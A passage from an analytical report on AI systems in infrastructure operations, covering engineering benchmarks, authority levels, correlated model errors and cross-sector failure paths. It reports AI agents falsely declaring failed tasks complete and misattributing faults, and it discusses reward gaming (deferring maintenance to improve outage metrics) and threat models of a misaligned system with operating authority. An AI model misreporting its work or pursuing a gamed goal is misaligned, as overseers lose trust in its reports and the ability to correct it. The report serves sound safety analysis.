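Much then depends on how the model is connected to its tools. Trashchenkov ran four models in two different harnesses, which are programs that give a model its task, let it use tools and collect its answer. All four scored lower in the harness designed for editing code, where GLM-4.6 scored 0.44 out of 1, compared with 0.78 in the other. Trashchenkov ran each combination only once, but most of the lower scores came from wrong answers rather than formatting errors. Two utilities could therefore buy the same model and get quite different levels of expertise.

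A coordinating model also has to choose the right tool. *EngiWorld* (Gao, Qu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 306 tasks in 26 engineering programs, including ones for designing parts, circuit boards and buildings. The best model, Claude Opus 5, scored 44.7 out of 100. When the models had to choose a suitable program themselves, they scored only 30 percent as high as when someone had chosen it for them. Newer models have since come out, but choosing the tool was still a serious obstacle in mid-2026.

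These studies support the claim that extra training and good tools can each help a general model. If a company can add them cheaply, it has less reason to rely on what the model knows unaided. But none of the studies compares one general model against a coordinator and a set of sector specialists on the same infrastructure problems.

### Best performance and dependable performance

Most of these scores come from one attempt at each question. An operator who asks similar questions every day needs a model that is right nearly every time, even when the wording changes. If a model is right 98 percent of the time, someone who asks it 50 questions a day will get about one wrong answer a day. In *EngiBench*, rewording the problems barely changed the models' average score, which went from 5.37 to 5.34, but the average does not show whether each model gave the same answers to both versions.

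The way an agent receives its information can matter more. Gao and colleagues tested putting engineering drawings directly in the task message instead of in files that the agent had to find and open. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on tasks it carried out through screenshots rose from 15 to 32, but it failed five tasks it had solved before. Every model also scored lower on tasks with screenshots than on tasks with typed commands. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 2 with screenshots and 48 with typed commands. The two sets of tasks were different, but the gap suggests that a system might struggle to read control room displays.

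Scores on the nuclear exam were similarly uneven. The version that passed the most papers scored 88 percent on a 2015 paper for one type of reactor and 68 percent on the 2015 paper for the other type. Further training helped less on the second paper than elsewhere, so Hwang and colleagues think the training questions covered it poorly. A utility that had tested the model only on the first paper would have greatly overestimated its ability.

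Real work is also messier than most tests. Naser and colleagues warn that written questions can leave out the untidy constraints of real projects, and Trashchenkov's agents did not have to use professional engineering software. The *EngiWorld* tasks did require such software, which may be one reason scores on them were so much lower.

A model that fails and reports success is much more dangerous than one that reports the failure. In *EngiWorld*, the two strongest models tested, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, declared the task complete in 87 percent and 74 percent of their failures, respectively. One agent gave a mounting hole a role that did not match the original circuit board, but reported that it had met every requirement. Weaker models more often ran out of time, which at least makes the failure obvious.

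### Problems that combine fields

Good knowledge of several subjects doesn't guarantee a good answer to a problem that needs all of them. If a model is right 90 percent of the time in each of three fields, and its errors are independent, it will get all three parts of a problem right about 73 percent of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). It also has to notice how the parts affect one another. Tests that combine fields should measure errors within each field separately from missed interactions, because better knowledge of each field would reduce the former but might not reduce the latter.

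*PowerBench* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) comes close to such a test, though within a single sector. It tested nine models on 300 questions, which they answered by searching artificial records for 761 pieces of power equipment and doing calculations. The records included hourly readings, inspection reports and rules for judging faults. GPT-5.6 Sol got 85 and 89 percent completely right on the two kinds of question about single devices, but 49 percent right on questions that compared several devices. Every other model scored below 14 percent on the comparison questions, and most were near zero.

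Accumulated errors could explain some of this. If a question involved four devices and GPT-5.6 Sol had an 85 percent chance of analysing each one correctly, it would get all four right 52 percent of the time, close to its actual score. But the same rough calculation doesn't work for another model, Doubao-Seed-Evolving. It scored 87 percent on the type of single-device question it found harder, so it should have got about 56 percent of the comparisons right, but it got none right.

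Kimi K3 found 69 percent of the sources it needed for the comparisons, more than any other model, but answered fewer than 3 percent of the comparisons correctly. Wang and colleagues conclude that even with enough evidence, models failed at analysing each device, comparing the results or putting the answer together. They limited each question to 50 tool calls and five minutes, so a control room with more time might get better answers.

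*EngiWorld* includes tasks that pass work between several engineering programs, such as exporting a design from one and analysing it in another. Only 6 of 168 attempts succeeded. After adjusting for the difficulty of each program, the models kept 11 percent of their single-program score. In one failure, a drawing lost its scale when the agent moved it to the next program. In another, a table of measurements had the wrong column name.

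The agents sometimes failed for reasons other than the engineering. For four of these tasks, Gao and colleagues also ran a version in which the agents could choose their own software and order of work. All 28 attempts at the original version failed, but 13 of 28 attempts at the freer version succeeded. The freer version was also easier to pass because the checkers looked only at the final design. Even so, the agents evidently knew enough to produce many of these designs, but failed at the handovers in the original version.

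This result partly supports the optimist, because it suggests that one model can hold the knowledge needed for a complicated problem. But infrastructure involves many handovers that no one can eliminate, because gas and electricity companies keep different records in different formats, as the investigators of the Texas blackout found. An agent that loses the scale of a drawing might also mistake a "gas day" for a calendar day.

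Neither *PowerBench* nor *EngiWorld* includes a problem that spans more than one infrastructure sector. Combining fields is therefore the least tested of the three abilities. High scores on separate tests of gas, power and weather would not show that a model could have foreseen what happened in Texas.

A more direct test could recreate the Texas freeze in a simulator that covers both gas and electricity. The model would receive the weather forecast, the gas companies' lists of sites and a map of the electrical circuits, then decide which customers to disconnect. The simulator would calculate how much gas the power stations lost as a result. Kant argues that tests of system engineering should change while the agent is working, since a fixed task can't show whether the agent adapts. For example, a well might freeze halfway through the test, or a company might correct its list.

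A gas engineer and a power engineer should take the same test, both separately and together. Their separate results would show how much is lost by dividing the expertise. The model should also have to beat the two working together, because operators can arrange that without any AI, much as the transmission companies north of Texas did in 2021.

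## From expert advice to operating authority

A model that beat a gas engineer and a power engineer in a simulated Texas freeze would show that it can work out which customers to disconnect. The electricity company would still have to decide whether to let it disconnect them. Operating authority on a grid, meaning what a system may do by itself, has never depended much on expertise. The relays that cut off 5 percent of Britain's demand in August 2019 only compare the frequency with a setting, but they acted without anyone's approval. Engineers trust a relay because it does one thing, at a setting that someone chose and tested in advance.

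### Four levels of authority

Suppose a local electricity company in Texas had used an AI system in February 2021, when the company was about to switch off circuits that powered gas wells. The system could have had any of the following kinds of authority.

| Authority | What the system could have done | Who could have stopped it |
|---|---|---|
| Advises | Warn the controller that a circuit on the list feeds a gas well | The controller, by ignoring the warning |
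| Acts after approval | Draw up a better list and switch off those circuits once the controller agreed | The controller, by refusing |
| Acts alone within fixed limits | Swap one circuit for another, without changing the total cut or touching a hospital's supply | A supervisor, by taking back control |
| Acts alone without fixed limits | Decide how much demand to cut, and whose | Only someone able to shut the system off |

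An AI system that gives advice and one that acts after approval look much alike, since a person decides in both cases, but they differ when that person is overworked. A controller who has no time for advice carries on as before, but one who approves every action without reading it has in effect handed control to the AI.

*Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026) uses a similar scale based on what the human does. People can approve each action ("in the loop"), supervise and step in when necessary ("on the loop"), or set the goals and limits and leave the rest to the machine ("in command"). Every mode sets fixed limits on the system. Where people are physically too slow, as in balancing a grid within milliseconds, the paper allows a machine to run without routine supervision, but only inside predefined safety constraints.

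They also expect operators to use several modes at once. The same system might adjust voltages by itself but need approval before reconnecting a city, so asking how autonomous a system is makes little sense without naming the action.

### What AI systems may change today

One of the clearest examples of language models at work in grid operations is at the California ISO, which coordinates grid reliability across much of the western United States. Every day it receives more than 500 new requests to take generators out of service and about 200 for transmission equipment, and its analysts spend around 40 hours reviewing them. Khuhro, in *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations*, describes a group of AI agents that now analyses more than 500 next-day requests in under eight minutes each night. They compare each request with past outages and flag anything unusual. Other agents answer questions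 about operating procedures or monitor the most critical outages as conditions change. A coordinating program passes information between these specialized agents, so no single agent runs the whole system.

These agents advise human reviewers, who make the final decision and can see the evidence behind each recommendation. Khuhro, an executive at OATI, the company that built the software, reports results on speed but gives no figure for how often the agents overlook a dangerous outage. When asked about this at a conference, the panel recommended comparing the AI's results with those of older methods and having people check for what it missed, which works only if those people keep checking carefully. Forty hours for 700 requests is about three and a half minutes each, and a reviewer who spent ten seconds on an AI summary would not be doing the same check.

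Khuhro also argues that a grid needs AI built for the energy industry. If a Californian grid operator asks which outages affect "COI", meaning the California-Oregon Intertie transmission link, a general chatbot might interpret the letters as "certificate of insurance". This is a weak argument against general models, because the operator could give the chatbot a list of abbreviations.

*A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) describes another adviser, GridOptions, as the first AI decision-support tool in a transmission operator's control room. GridOptions presents evidence for and against several possible actions and leaves the choice to the human operator. The idea is that people who can only accept or reject a single recommendation tend to rely on it too much or too little.

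Railways and air traffic control divide authority in a similar way. Software at Swiss Federal Railways suggests routes to dispatchers, and air traffic controllers remain responsible for safety whatever their tools recommend. Leyli-abadi and colleagues compared decisions in electricity, rail and air traffic and found many similarities, especially between rail and air traffic, although the consequences were specific to each sector. This suggests that one design for an AI adviser could serve several sectors, though it doesn't follow that a single adviser should serve them all.

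The Energy Department's Genesis Mission is developing more tools for studying the grid or advising its operators. In July, the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory announced that it would test emergency-support tools with Amazon Web Services in a laboratory control centre (PNNL, 2026). The tools are meant to help with decisions such as where to shut off power during a wildfire, but an operator would still make the decision. The programme also includes a proposed national AI platform that would support operators in real time.

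The programme's planning tools have produced more results so far. According to Brookhaven National Laboratory's *From Vision to Reality*, one AI model of the grid passed a test on a year of operating data from Hydro-Québec's transmission network, which has 1,200 buses (the points where lines and equipment meet). The laboratory is using related models to build GridSearch, a tool for studying whether the grid can take a new data centre. *Brookhaven Lab, Amazon Web Services Partner to Connect AI Data Centers* puts the time for a simulation at minutes instead of months. An error in such a study could still cause trouble, but engineers have time to find it before anyone builds anything. The department also wants to make connection decisions up to 100 times faster, which POWER Magazine lists as a target, not a result.

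Water companies can buy agents that connect to their operational systems. The software vendor Xylem Vue writes in Water Online that the rules for such an agent belong in the software layer that controls its access to those systems. The same agent could then advise staff at one company and operate systems at another, depending on the permissions each company sets. This design lets companies decide how much authority to give an agent, but it is not evidence that the agent would use that authority well.

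AI systems have acted alone mostly in industrial control, often using reinforcement learning, a method in which a program learns from the results of its actions. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) reports energy savings of about 9 and 13 percent at two commercial sites where such a program ran the cooling. The work grew out of a system for Google's data centres, where operators could switch back to the ordinary controls at any time. The language-model agents at the Korean air-drying plant also acted alone within fixed limits and usually reached their target.

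More ambitious projects are under way. Google DeepMind and Commonwealth Fusion Systems are among those applying AI to real-time control of fusion plasmas, according to POWER Magazine. *Microsoft's $60 Million Genesis Mission Commitment Puts Nuclear AI at the Center* (Larson, 2026) describes a partnership to automate the control of nuclear reactors at national laboratories.

The cooling and air-drying systems each controlled one kind of equipment and had an easily measured target, such as temperature or energy use. A system running both a gas network and an electricity network would have neither advantage. Success in cooling is good evidence that companies can safely give an AI system some authority, but poor evidence about how much authority one system should have across sectors.

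### New York's audit

Regulators know little about how utilities use AI. On 17 September 2026, New York's Public Service Commission opened an inquiry into the use of AI by electricity, gas and water companies. Walton (2026), in *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in 'growing dependency'*, reports the regulators' concern that this use creates new risks for critical infrastructure. The companies had 60 days, until mid-November, to list every use of AI in their operations and disclose their AI policies.

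The utilities must then report their AI use twice a year, according to The News International's *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use* (2026), which describes the requirement as one of the first of its kind in the country. Some uses were already public. Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector* explains that New York companies use AI to forecast outages and electricity demand, and that the state's power authority uses it to analyse drone data so crews can manage vegetation. But the regulators considered the full extent of AI use unclear.

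The inquiry is stronger evidence of poor tracking than of danger, because the commission already supervised these companies closely and still had to ask them what they were running. Regulators that haven't asked may know even less.

Its definition of an AI system covers machines that make "predictions, recommendations, or decisions", which includes both demand forecasts and programs that open valves. Companies must also state whether each system uses classical machine learning or generative AI. This is useful, but regulators can infer little from it about how much authority a system has. A generative model that drafts customer letters can do less damage than an old statistical program that controls a pump. The inventory would be more useful to regulators if each entry stated what the system may change without approval, who can override it and how often they have done so.

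### Slow answers, old readings and manual valves

A company that wanted to give an AI system more authority would first run into practical limits, such as response time. Data centres can change their demand within tens of milliseconds, according to PNNL. That is too fast for a human operator or for a large language model that needs several seconds to read the data and compose an answer. In the Iberian blackout, 24 seconds passed between the first loss of generation and Spain's separation from its neighbours. A model that took 20 seconds to respond would have left four seconds to act, and its answer would have relied on readings from before the second and third groups of generators disconnected.

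Human operators can't react quickly enough to some events, so they choose relay settings and reserves in advance. A slow model could do the same, and smaller AI programs can respond much faster. Slowness is therefore a reason not to use a large model in the fastest layer of control, but it doesn't rule out using one for dispatch, maintenance or planning.

Out-of-date measurements affect all the layers. If a breaker opens and its new position takes ten minutes to reach the AI system, the system may recommend sending power down a line that is no longer in service, because the old reading looks just like a current one. According to Khuhro, PNNL's Alex Anderson warns that stale data can lead AI agents to give invalid answers and could contribute to cascading failures. Language models can also invent categories of data or write a database query in the wrong language.

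PNNL's approach is to store grid data in a standard vocabulary and have agents follow the steps an experienced operator would. An agent checks for overloaded lines and voltages outside their limits, looks for other paths the power could take, and checks what the generators can still provide. It then runs a conventional simulation to test whether the grid could survive another failure after the recommended action. This last step should catch many reasoning errors, but it won't catch an outdated breaker reading, because the simulation would start from the same reading.

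Even a correct decision may need someone to carry it out by hand. Staff in Spain had to switch on the shunt reactors manually, so an AI system that detected the danger that morning would have needed their help however much authority it had. At San Bruno, the National Transportation Safety Board found that the gas company took 95 minutes to stop gas flowing to the ruptured pipe, partly because the line had no automatic or remotely controlled shut-off valves nearby. An AI system that recognised the rupture at once might still have had to wait for a mechanic to drive to the valve.

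Robots might eventually do some of this work, but infrastructure companies mostly use them for inspection. Sharma and Pursiainen give the examples of drones for transmission towers and underwater vehicles for cables. They say that turning a valve is trivial for people but difficult for robots, particularly in bad weather or on rough ground. Robots can also get lost. A robot that maps an unfamiliar place as it moves has to match what its sensors detect with landmarks it has recorded, and a wrong match can make both the map and its estimate of its position inaccurate. A row of identical pumps in a pumping station could easily cause wrong matches.

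### Knowing whether the equipment is real

An AI system with operating authority also has to judge its own situation correctly, starting with whether the equipment it controls is real. Engineering skill doesn't guarantee that it will. A dispatcher who isn't sure whether an alarm is part of a drill will usually phone someone before opening a breaker. An AI system could know more about breakers than the dispatcher and still lack the habit of stopping to ask when something seems inconsistent.

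This habit matters a great deal in infrastructure, because an AI system that had practised on a good simulator of a power station would find much the same readings and controls at the station itself. If it mistook the station for the simulator, it might try something drastic to see what happened. Mistaking the simulator for the station would do little harm, so a cautious system should treat its surroundings as real whenever it is unsure.

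Leyli-abadi and colleagues describe a proposal for an AI agent to alert the operator in advance when it has little confidence in its next action. This would help when the agent has doubts but not when it is confidently wrong, as happened at the Korean plant, where an agent blamed the equipment when a setting didn't move, although the agent had sent no commands. A company that lets an AI system act alone within fixed limits would do better to enforce those limits with separate equipment that the system can't change, and to keep its simulators disconnected from the plant.

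### Crises that nobody planned for

Sharma and Pursiainen have a broader objection to autonomy, which would apply even to a system that could always determine its location correctly.

1. Designers build AI systems to handle variation that past data can represent.
2. Crises in infrastructure involve surprises and cascading failures that go beyond what the designers assumed.
3. In conditions that are new to it, an AI system may do nothing, fall back on a rigid routine, repeat an earlier response or behave erratically.
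4. So people should set the limits of AI systems in advance and take strategic decisions themselves in a crisis.

They don't expect better technology to remove the problem. Some risks are beyond anyone's imagination, and some crises make sense only afterwards, if at all. Because so many other services depend on electricity and communications, an AI error in either sector could also spread far beyond it.

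The argument draws on earlier research and safety standards rather than on trials, and its first premise fits some AI systems better than others. A program that has learned only from one grid's normal operation may well fail when the grid does something new. A general model has also learned physics and trained on accounts of disasters elsewhere. The Iberian blackout was the first of its kind, but textbooks have for generations explained how reactive power affects voltage. Many unforeseen crises are new combinations of familiar mechanisms, and a system with broad knowledge might recognise one sooner than a specialist would, though whether it would do so reliably is unknown.

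People have trouble with novel crises too. In 1979, a relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, and cooling water escaped from the reactor. A light in the control room showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. The operators, who had been trained to avoid overfilling the system, cut back the emergency cooling, and part of the core melted. They fell back on a rigid routine, as Sharma and Pursiainen fear an AI system would. The engineers who damped the oscillations in Spain's power grid in 2025 also followed a procedure that made another problem worse.

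Sharma and Pursiainen accept this point. They write that people under stress make more misjudgements, pay attention to fewer things and tolerate less complexity. A stream of AI alerts can make the overload worse. They conclude that neither people nor AI systems are good enough alone, and that people are still better at interpreting a situation in context and at improvising. The transmission companies north of Texas improvised sensibly in 2021 by contacting gas operators to find out which sites needed power.

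Neither operators nor an AI system could handle an event that nobody could imagine, so it is more useful to compare how operators, an AI system and the two together handle the same unfamiliar emergency. A company could do this on a simulator, provided the designers kept the emergency secret from all participants, including the AI system. If the AI system did best alone, Sharma and Pursiainen's practical case for human control of technical decisions would be much weaker.

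People would keep a moral and political role. Someone has to choose whether a hospital or a water treatment works gets the last of the available power, and answer for that choice afterwards. A more accurate forecast helps with the choice but doesn't settle which should take priority. Officials can set some of these priorities in advance with lists of critical customers, if the lists are more complete than those in Texas were.

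Keeping people in command during a crisis requires giving them regular practice. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that automating routine work leaves people with the hardest cases while taking away the practice that would prepare them. An operator who took over from an AI system in an emergency would be out of practice, under stress, and facing a situation that the system had failed to handle. Sharma and Pursiainen recommend substantial investment in simulator training and exercises, partly for this reason. American nuclear regulators already require reactor operators to work a minimum number of shifts each quarter to keep their licences active. A utility that relied on AI for daily operation would need a similar rule, and would sometimes have to let people run the plant when the AI system could have run it better.

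## What could go wrong when many sectors rely on one system

If a utility's operators stay in practice, they can take over when its AI system fails. This works less well if the gas company, the water company and the telephone network all rely on the same system, because their operators may all have to take over at the same time, when each is short of something the others normally supply. Safety engineers analyzed simultaneous failures long before AI, and much of their arithmetic applies to AI models too.

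### Why a second safeguard may add little

A driverless car can avoid a collision by steering or braking, so if one system breaks, it can still use the other. But *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) points out that neither works well on a slippery road. The road surface is a common cause, meaning that it impairs both systems at once, so having two gives little protection against it.

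Suppose a gas pipeline has two safeguards against overpressure, and each fails once in every 1,000 times it is needed. If the failures are independent, both safeguards fail together once in a million times (0.001 × 0.001). But if 10 percent of each safeguard's failures come from a cause that disables both, such as a bad batch of sensors, they fail together about once in 10,000 times (0.1 × 0.001). The chance that both fail independently adds less than one in a million.

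Engineers call the shared fraction, here 0.1, the beta factor. According to *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (2026), it is still the default way to model common-cause failures in standards such as IEC 61508, which covers safety-related electronics.

| Number of safeguards | All fail, if failures are independent | All fail, if 10% of failures share a cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | once in 1,000 | once in 1,000 |
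| 2 | once in a million | about once in 10,000 |
| 3 | once in a billion | about once in 10,000 |

The third safeguard adds almost nothing, because the shared cause disables it along with the other two. The error from ignoring the shared cause grows with the number of safeguards. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) considers stacking AI safety techniques that each fail once in 100 times. Five of them would fail together once in ten billion times if they were independent. With a beta factor of 0.1, they would fail together once in 1,000 times.

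Two copies of one AI model share any mistake the model learned, so the beta factor for such mistakes is nearly 1, the worst case. It may be slightly lower because models choose their words partly at random, so two copies can answer the same question differently. *A Byzantine Fault Tolerance Approach towards AI Safety* (2025) favours running several AI modules side by side so that the others can catch a faulty one, but it accepts that identical modules might all misjudge the same unfamiliar obstacle.

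### How often different models make the same mistake

Getting a second opinion from another company's model helps less than an operator might hope, because different models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with the 33 percent expected if they had guessed at random. Models from the same company made more similar errors, but so did more accurate models, even when their makers and designs differed. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to nearly every question that both got wrong, though Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

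These figures measure how alike the mistakes are, not how often two models are wrong together. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give an exact formula for the latter. If the models' error rates are p₁ and p₂, and the correlation between their errors is ρ, then

chance that both are wrong = p₁ × p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

The first term is the overlap that would happen by chance, and the second is the extra overlap from shared errors. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 models on true and false claims, using simple classifiers to read each model's judgement from its internal activity. The average correlation between models was 0.36 within a family and 0.26 across families. Suppose two advisers with either correlation each get one question in a hundred wrong, like the model that was mistaken about pumps restarting.

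| Second adviser | Correlation of errors | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Makes unrelated errors | 0 | once in 10,000 |
| Model from another family | 0.26 | about once in 370 |
| Model from the same family | 0.36 | about once in 270 |
| Copy that always gives the same answers | 1 | once in 100 |

A model from another family is better than a copy, but if each model made one error in a hundred, the pair would still be wrong together about 27 times as often as independent advisers. In the experiment, choosing another family barely mattered. Pairs from the same family both accepted 9.8 percent of false claims, compared with 8.9 percent for pairs from different families, and with another type of classifier the difference went slightly the other way. These models made so many errors that chance explained about half of the overlap. At one error in a hundred, chance would explain only about 4 percent,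 so a utility with accurate models might gain more from diversity. These estimates assume that the correlation stays the same as errors become rarer, which the experiment did not test.

Comparing models in pairs can also understate how often a whole group fails. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 mathematics problems. All 67 were wrong on 17 of the problems, or 5.2 percent, while a statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted about 2.3 percent. The true rate is uncertain with only 17 cases, and any errors in the marking key could have made correct answers count as shared failures. But if every model gets a problem wrong, neither a vote among them nor a program that picks the best model for each question can get it right.

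Adding more models soon stops helping. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine models judged 1,000 items, and the average correlation between their errors was 0.391. A standard formula gives the number of independent judges they were worth:

effective votes = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18

With the same correlation, even a thousand judges would be worth fewer than 2.6 independent votes. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, while nine independent judges would be expected to all be wrong on fewer than one. In half of the mistakes on those items, the judges saw a contradiction that wasn't there.

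Voting can even do worse than relying on one good model. On questions about Colombian law, a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3 percent of the time, compared with 90.5 percent for the best model alone (*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026)). At least one model was right on 98.4 percent of the questions, but the others sometimes outvoted it. Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *More Agents, More Reliable?*, had three models read hazard warnings from a chemicals database. On substances with several warnings, the best model made no errors in 70 attempts and the worst made 30, while the majority vote was wrong once. Voting protected well against the worst model, which is useful when nobody knows in advance which model that is, but there were only nine substances.

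Human experts also share textbooks and habits, so it is fairer to compare AI models with people than with perfectly independent forecasters. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three AI models, and cites a range of 0.1 to 0.3 for people. By the formula above, the three models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters, while three people with a correlation of 0.2 are equivalent to about 2.1. The comparison is rough because the human range comes from an earlier study with different questions, but the gap is large.

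None of these tests involved running infrastructure. Better models will also make fewer mistakes, which reduces joint failures even if the remaining mistakes become more alike. The tests still undermine the assumption that a second vendor's model is an independent check. A company that relies on that assumption should measure how much the models' mistakes overlap on its own problems.

### The CrowdStrike outage of July 2024

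The best-known recent common-cause failure in software involved a security program, not a language model. CrowdStrike's program runs deep inside Windows, where a fault can crash the whole computer. On 19 July 2024, the company sent customers a small file of new detection rules. The rules required 21 pieces of information, but the program supplied only 20. When it tried to read the missing one, Windows crashed, and many computers crashed again every time they restarted.

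CrowdStrike had checked the file before releasing it. According to the company's own analysis, the checking program found nothing wrong because it made the same mistake as the file, expecting 21 pieces of information. Earlier rules of this type had worked because they never used the 21st.

The company withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but computers that kept crashing couldn't easily download a correction, so technicians had to repair many by hand. Microsoft estimated that the fault had affected 8.5 million computers, less than 1 percent of those running Windows. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, hospitals postponed operations, and some American emergency call centres lost service. Delta Air Lines took days longer to recover than its main rivals.

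An engineer tracing the physical connections between an airline and a hospital would not have found this link. Thapa and colleagues warn that shared models and synchronised automation can likewise spread failures along routes that don't appear in models of physical dependencies.

An AI vendor could avoid some of this by sending each new version to a few customers first, as CrowdStrike did with its rules after the outage. A staged release works well for a fault that crashes computers within minutes, but much less well for a mistake about what pumps do after a dip in frequency, because months may pass before the frequency dips, and by then every customer has the new version. Such a mistake is also harder to notice than a crash, because bad advice about pumps looks like any other advice.

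### The case for specialised systems

Each sector could instead have its own system. El-Mhamdi and colleagues give several security reasons for this, beyond limiting what each system can access. The more parameters a model has, the harder it is to protect from people who tamper with its training data. A general model also learns from a great variety of material, which makes bad data harder to recognise. A model that accepts longer inputs gives an outsider more to manipulate.

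Engineers can also describe a narrow system's job precisely enough to test it thoroughly. El-Mhamdi and colleagues cite SHA-256, a standard function that computes a short fingerprint of a file. Because it does only that, researchers have been able to study it for decades, and most modern software relies on it. Nobody can write an equally exact description of what a general assistant should do. El-Mhamdi and colleagues also cite a 2023 intrusion into Microsoft's cloud, which they say may have endangered all of Microsoft's customers as well as the American institutions the intruders were targeting.

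Besides the separation of powers, El-Mhamdi and colleagues discuss another political principle, subsidiarity, which is the idea that the lowest competent level of authority should deal with a problem. Under this principle, a water company's own system would manage its pumps, and a cross-sector system would handle only what one company can't, such as deciding which pumping stations should keep their power in a shortage.

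However, specialising a component limits what it can do but not how many organisations depend on it. SHA-256 is extremely specialised, and a flaw in it would still affect nearly everyone.

Specialised AI systems may also share weaknesses. Developers often make them by training a general model further, as with the model that took the nuclear exams, and an electricity specialist made from the same base model could keep many of that model's errors. Specialists made from different base models might still learn from the same textbooks. Specialised systems would also tend to miss links between sectors, as human specialists do. El-Mhamdi and colleagues themselves warn that tools adapted too closely to one setting can stop working outside it. They call this hypertelia, a biological term used for antlers so heavy that they hinder the deer.

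Defenders of general systems can reply that different models could check one another, whether or not they are specialised. Gorbett and colleagues describe one such check that doesn't require knowing the correct answer. For example, an operator could ask two models, in separate questions, whether a breaker is open and whether it is closed. If both models accept both claims, they share an error. But if both accept the false claim and reject the true one, the check misses the error because their answers are consistent. In the paper's tests, up to 37 percent of the claims that two models both accepted were false, and contradictions alone could prove only about 11 percent.

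They also trained a detector to find shared errors among the claims both models had accepted. On familiar types of claim, it ranked a shared error above a correct agreement about 82 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. On unfamiliar types, this fell to about 65 percent. Infrastructure companies most need such a detector in unfamiliar conditions, so it would be a weak safeguard by itself.

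A check that works in a different way should do better. The Byzantine fault tolerance paper suggests running a simpler rule-based system alongside neural networks, and a power company could use a physics simulation. But an outdated breaker reading would mislead these checks too. Tunctürk and colleagues point out that duplicating the last stage of a process can't correct an error from an earlier stage. The program that combines the answers can also fail. In their chemical example, a voting program that failed 5 percent of the time would have removed most of the benefit over the second-best model.

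### A shared error across sectors

Most of these failures would be expensive but not catastrophic. However, a shared error could cause a catastrophe, which here means great loss of life or a nationwide loss of essential services that people can't quickly restore.

1. Companies in many sectors rely on one model, or on models with similar errors.
2. The model has an error that matters only in unusual conditions, so nobody has found it.
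3. Those conditions affect many of the companies at about the same time.
4. The companies act on the model's answers before anyone corrects them.
5. Their services fail together, and each company needs the others in order to recover.

All of this could happen without a very capable AI or a bad motive. Extreme weather affects several sectors at once, as it did in Texas, and a dip in frequency reaches every customer on a grid within seconds.

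Sharing a model can make companies fail together even if it doesn't raise the average number of failures. Suppose 50 companies each have a 1 percent chance of failing in a severe freeze. On average, 0.5 companies fail per freeze, whether or not they share a model. If their failures are independent, the chance that ten or more fail together is less than one in ten billion. If the same error causes them all to fail, there is a 1 percent chance that all 50 fail and a 99 percent chance that none do. A regulator who looked only at each company's record might see no difference between the two cases until all 50 failed at once.

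After a storm, utilities often borrow repair crews from neighbours, but they can't if the same failure has hit those neighbours too. Physical damage also takes longer to fix than a wrong setting. The path is therefore least plausible where companies act slowly, keep independent limits on their equipment and can go back to working without the model. The Iberian blackout was very large, but most people had power again within a day because most equipment had disconnected before it could be damaged and operators knew how to restart the grid.

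### A wrong goal with operating authority

An AI system could also understand the world well but work towards the wrong result. For example, suppose a developer rewards a system for reducing the minutes customers spend without power. The system could improve its score by postponing maintenance that requires planned outages, and its results would look excellent until the equipment began to fail. Several things have to go wrong for this to become a catastrophe.

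1. Operators give a capable system authority over equipment in several sectors.
2. The system pursues a goal that differs from theirs in some important way.
3. Pursuing that goal does severe damage with the access the system has or can get.
4. People fail to notice in time, or can't stop it.

In *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, Luuk (2026) is sceptical of a related scenario, in which a superintelligent system rapidly gains catastrophic power. Luuk argues that intelligence isn't enough because the system also needs practical knowledge and control, meaning the actions it is able and permitted to take. It often has to get that knowledge from physical experiments, which take time no matter how intelligent the system is.

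Luuk tested this in a simulation where an agent tries out hypotheses to improve its abilities. An agent that always picked the best available hypothesis needed about 9 units of time when tests were quick and digital, but 902 when each test took a hundred times as long. Required approvals also slowed the agents. In the digital case, a highly intelligent agent was 8.6 times as fast as an ordinary one when neither needed approvals, but only 2.8 times as fast when both did. The simulation assumes that intelligence affects only which hypothesis an agent tests, so a system that could learn more from each test might do better.

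The argument is a good reason to doubt that an AI could gain power over the physical world in a few days through its own inventions. It is much less reassuring about infrastructure, where operators would give the AI the knowledge and control it needs, such as how to close the valves in a gas network. Luuk includes this case as a route to catastrophe called "disaster waiting to happen", in which the dangerous equipment already exists and little besides permission prevents its use.

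The safety researchers Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby raise another doubt, that an AI system would need people's cooperation to cause a disaster on this scale. Today it usually would, since people still have to drive to many of the valves and switches to operate them. But they might cooperate without realising it, because a technician who receives a plausible work order normally carries it out. The need for cooperation is therefore a safeguard only if the people involved understand enough to refuse.

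The four conditions may also share a cause, which would make them more likely to occur together. A single management decision to cut costs, for example, could lead a company to give its system broad authority, test its goals poorly and dismiss the staff who would have noticed a problem. Sceptics may argue that four unlikely conditions are very unlikely to occur together. If each had a one in ten chance, the chance of all four would be one in 10,000, but only if they were independent.

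### Nobody left to take over

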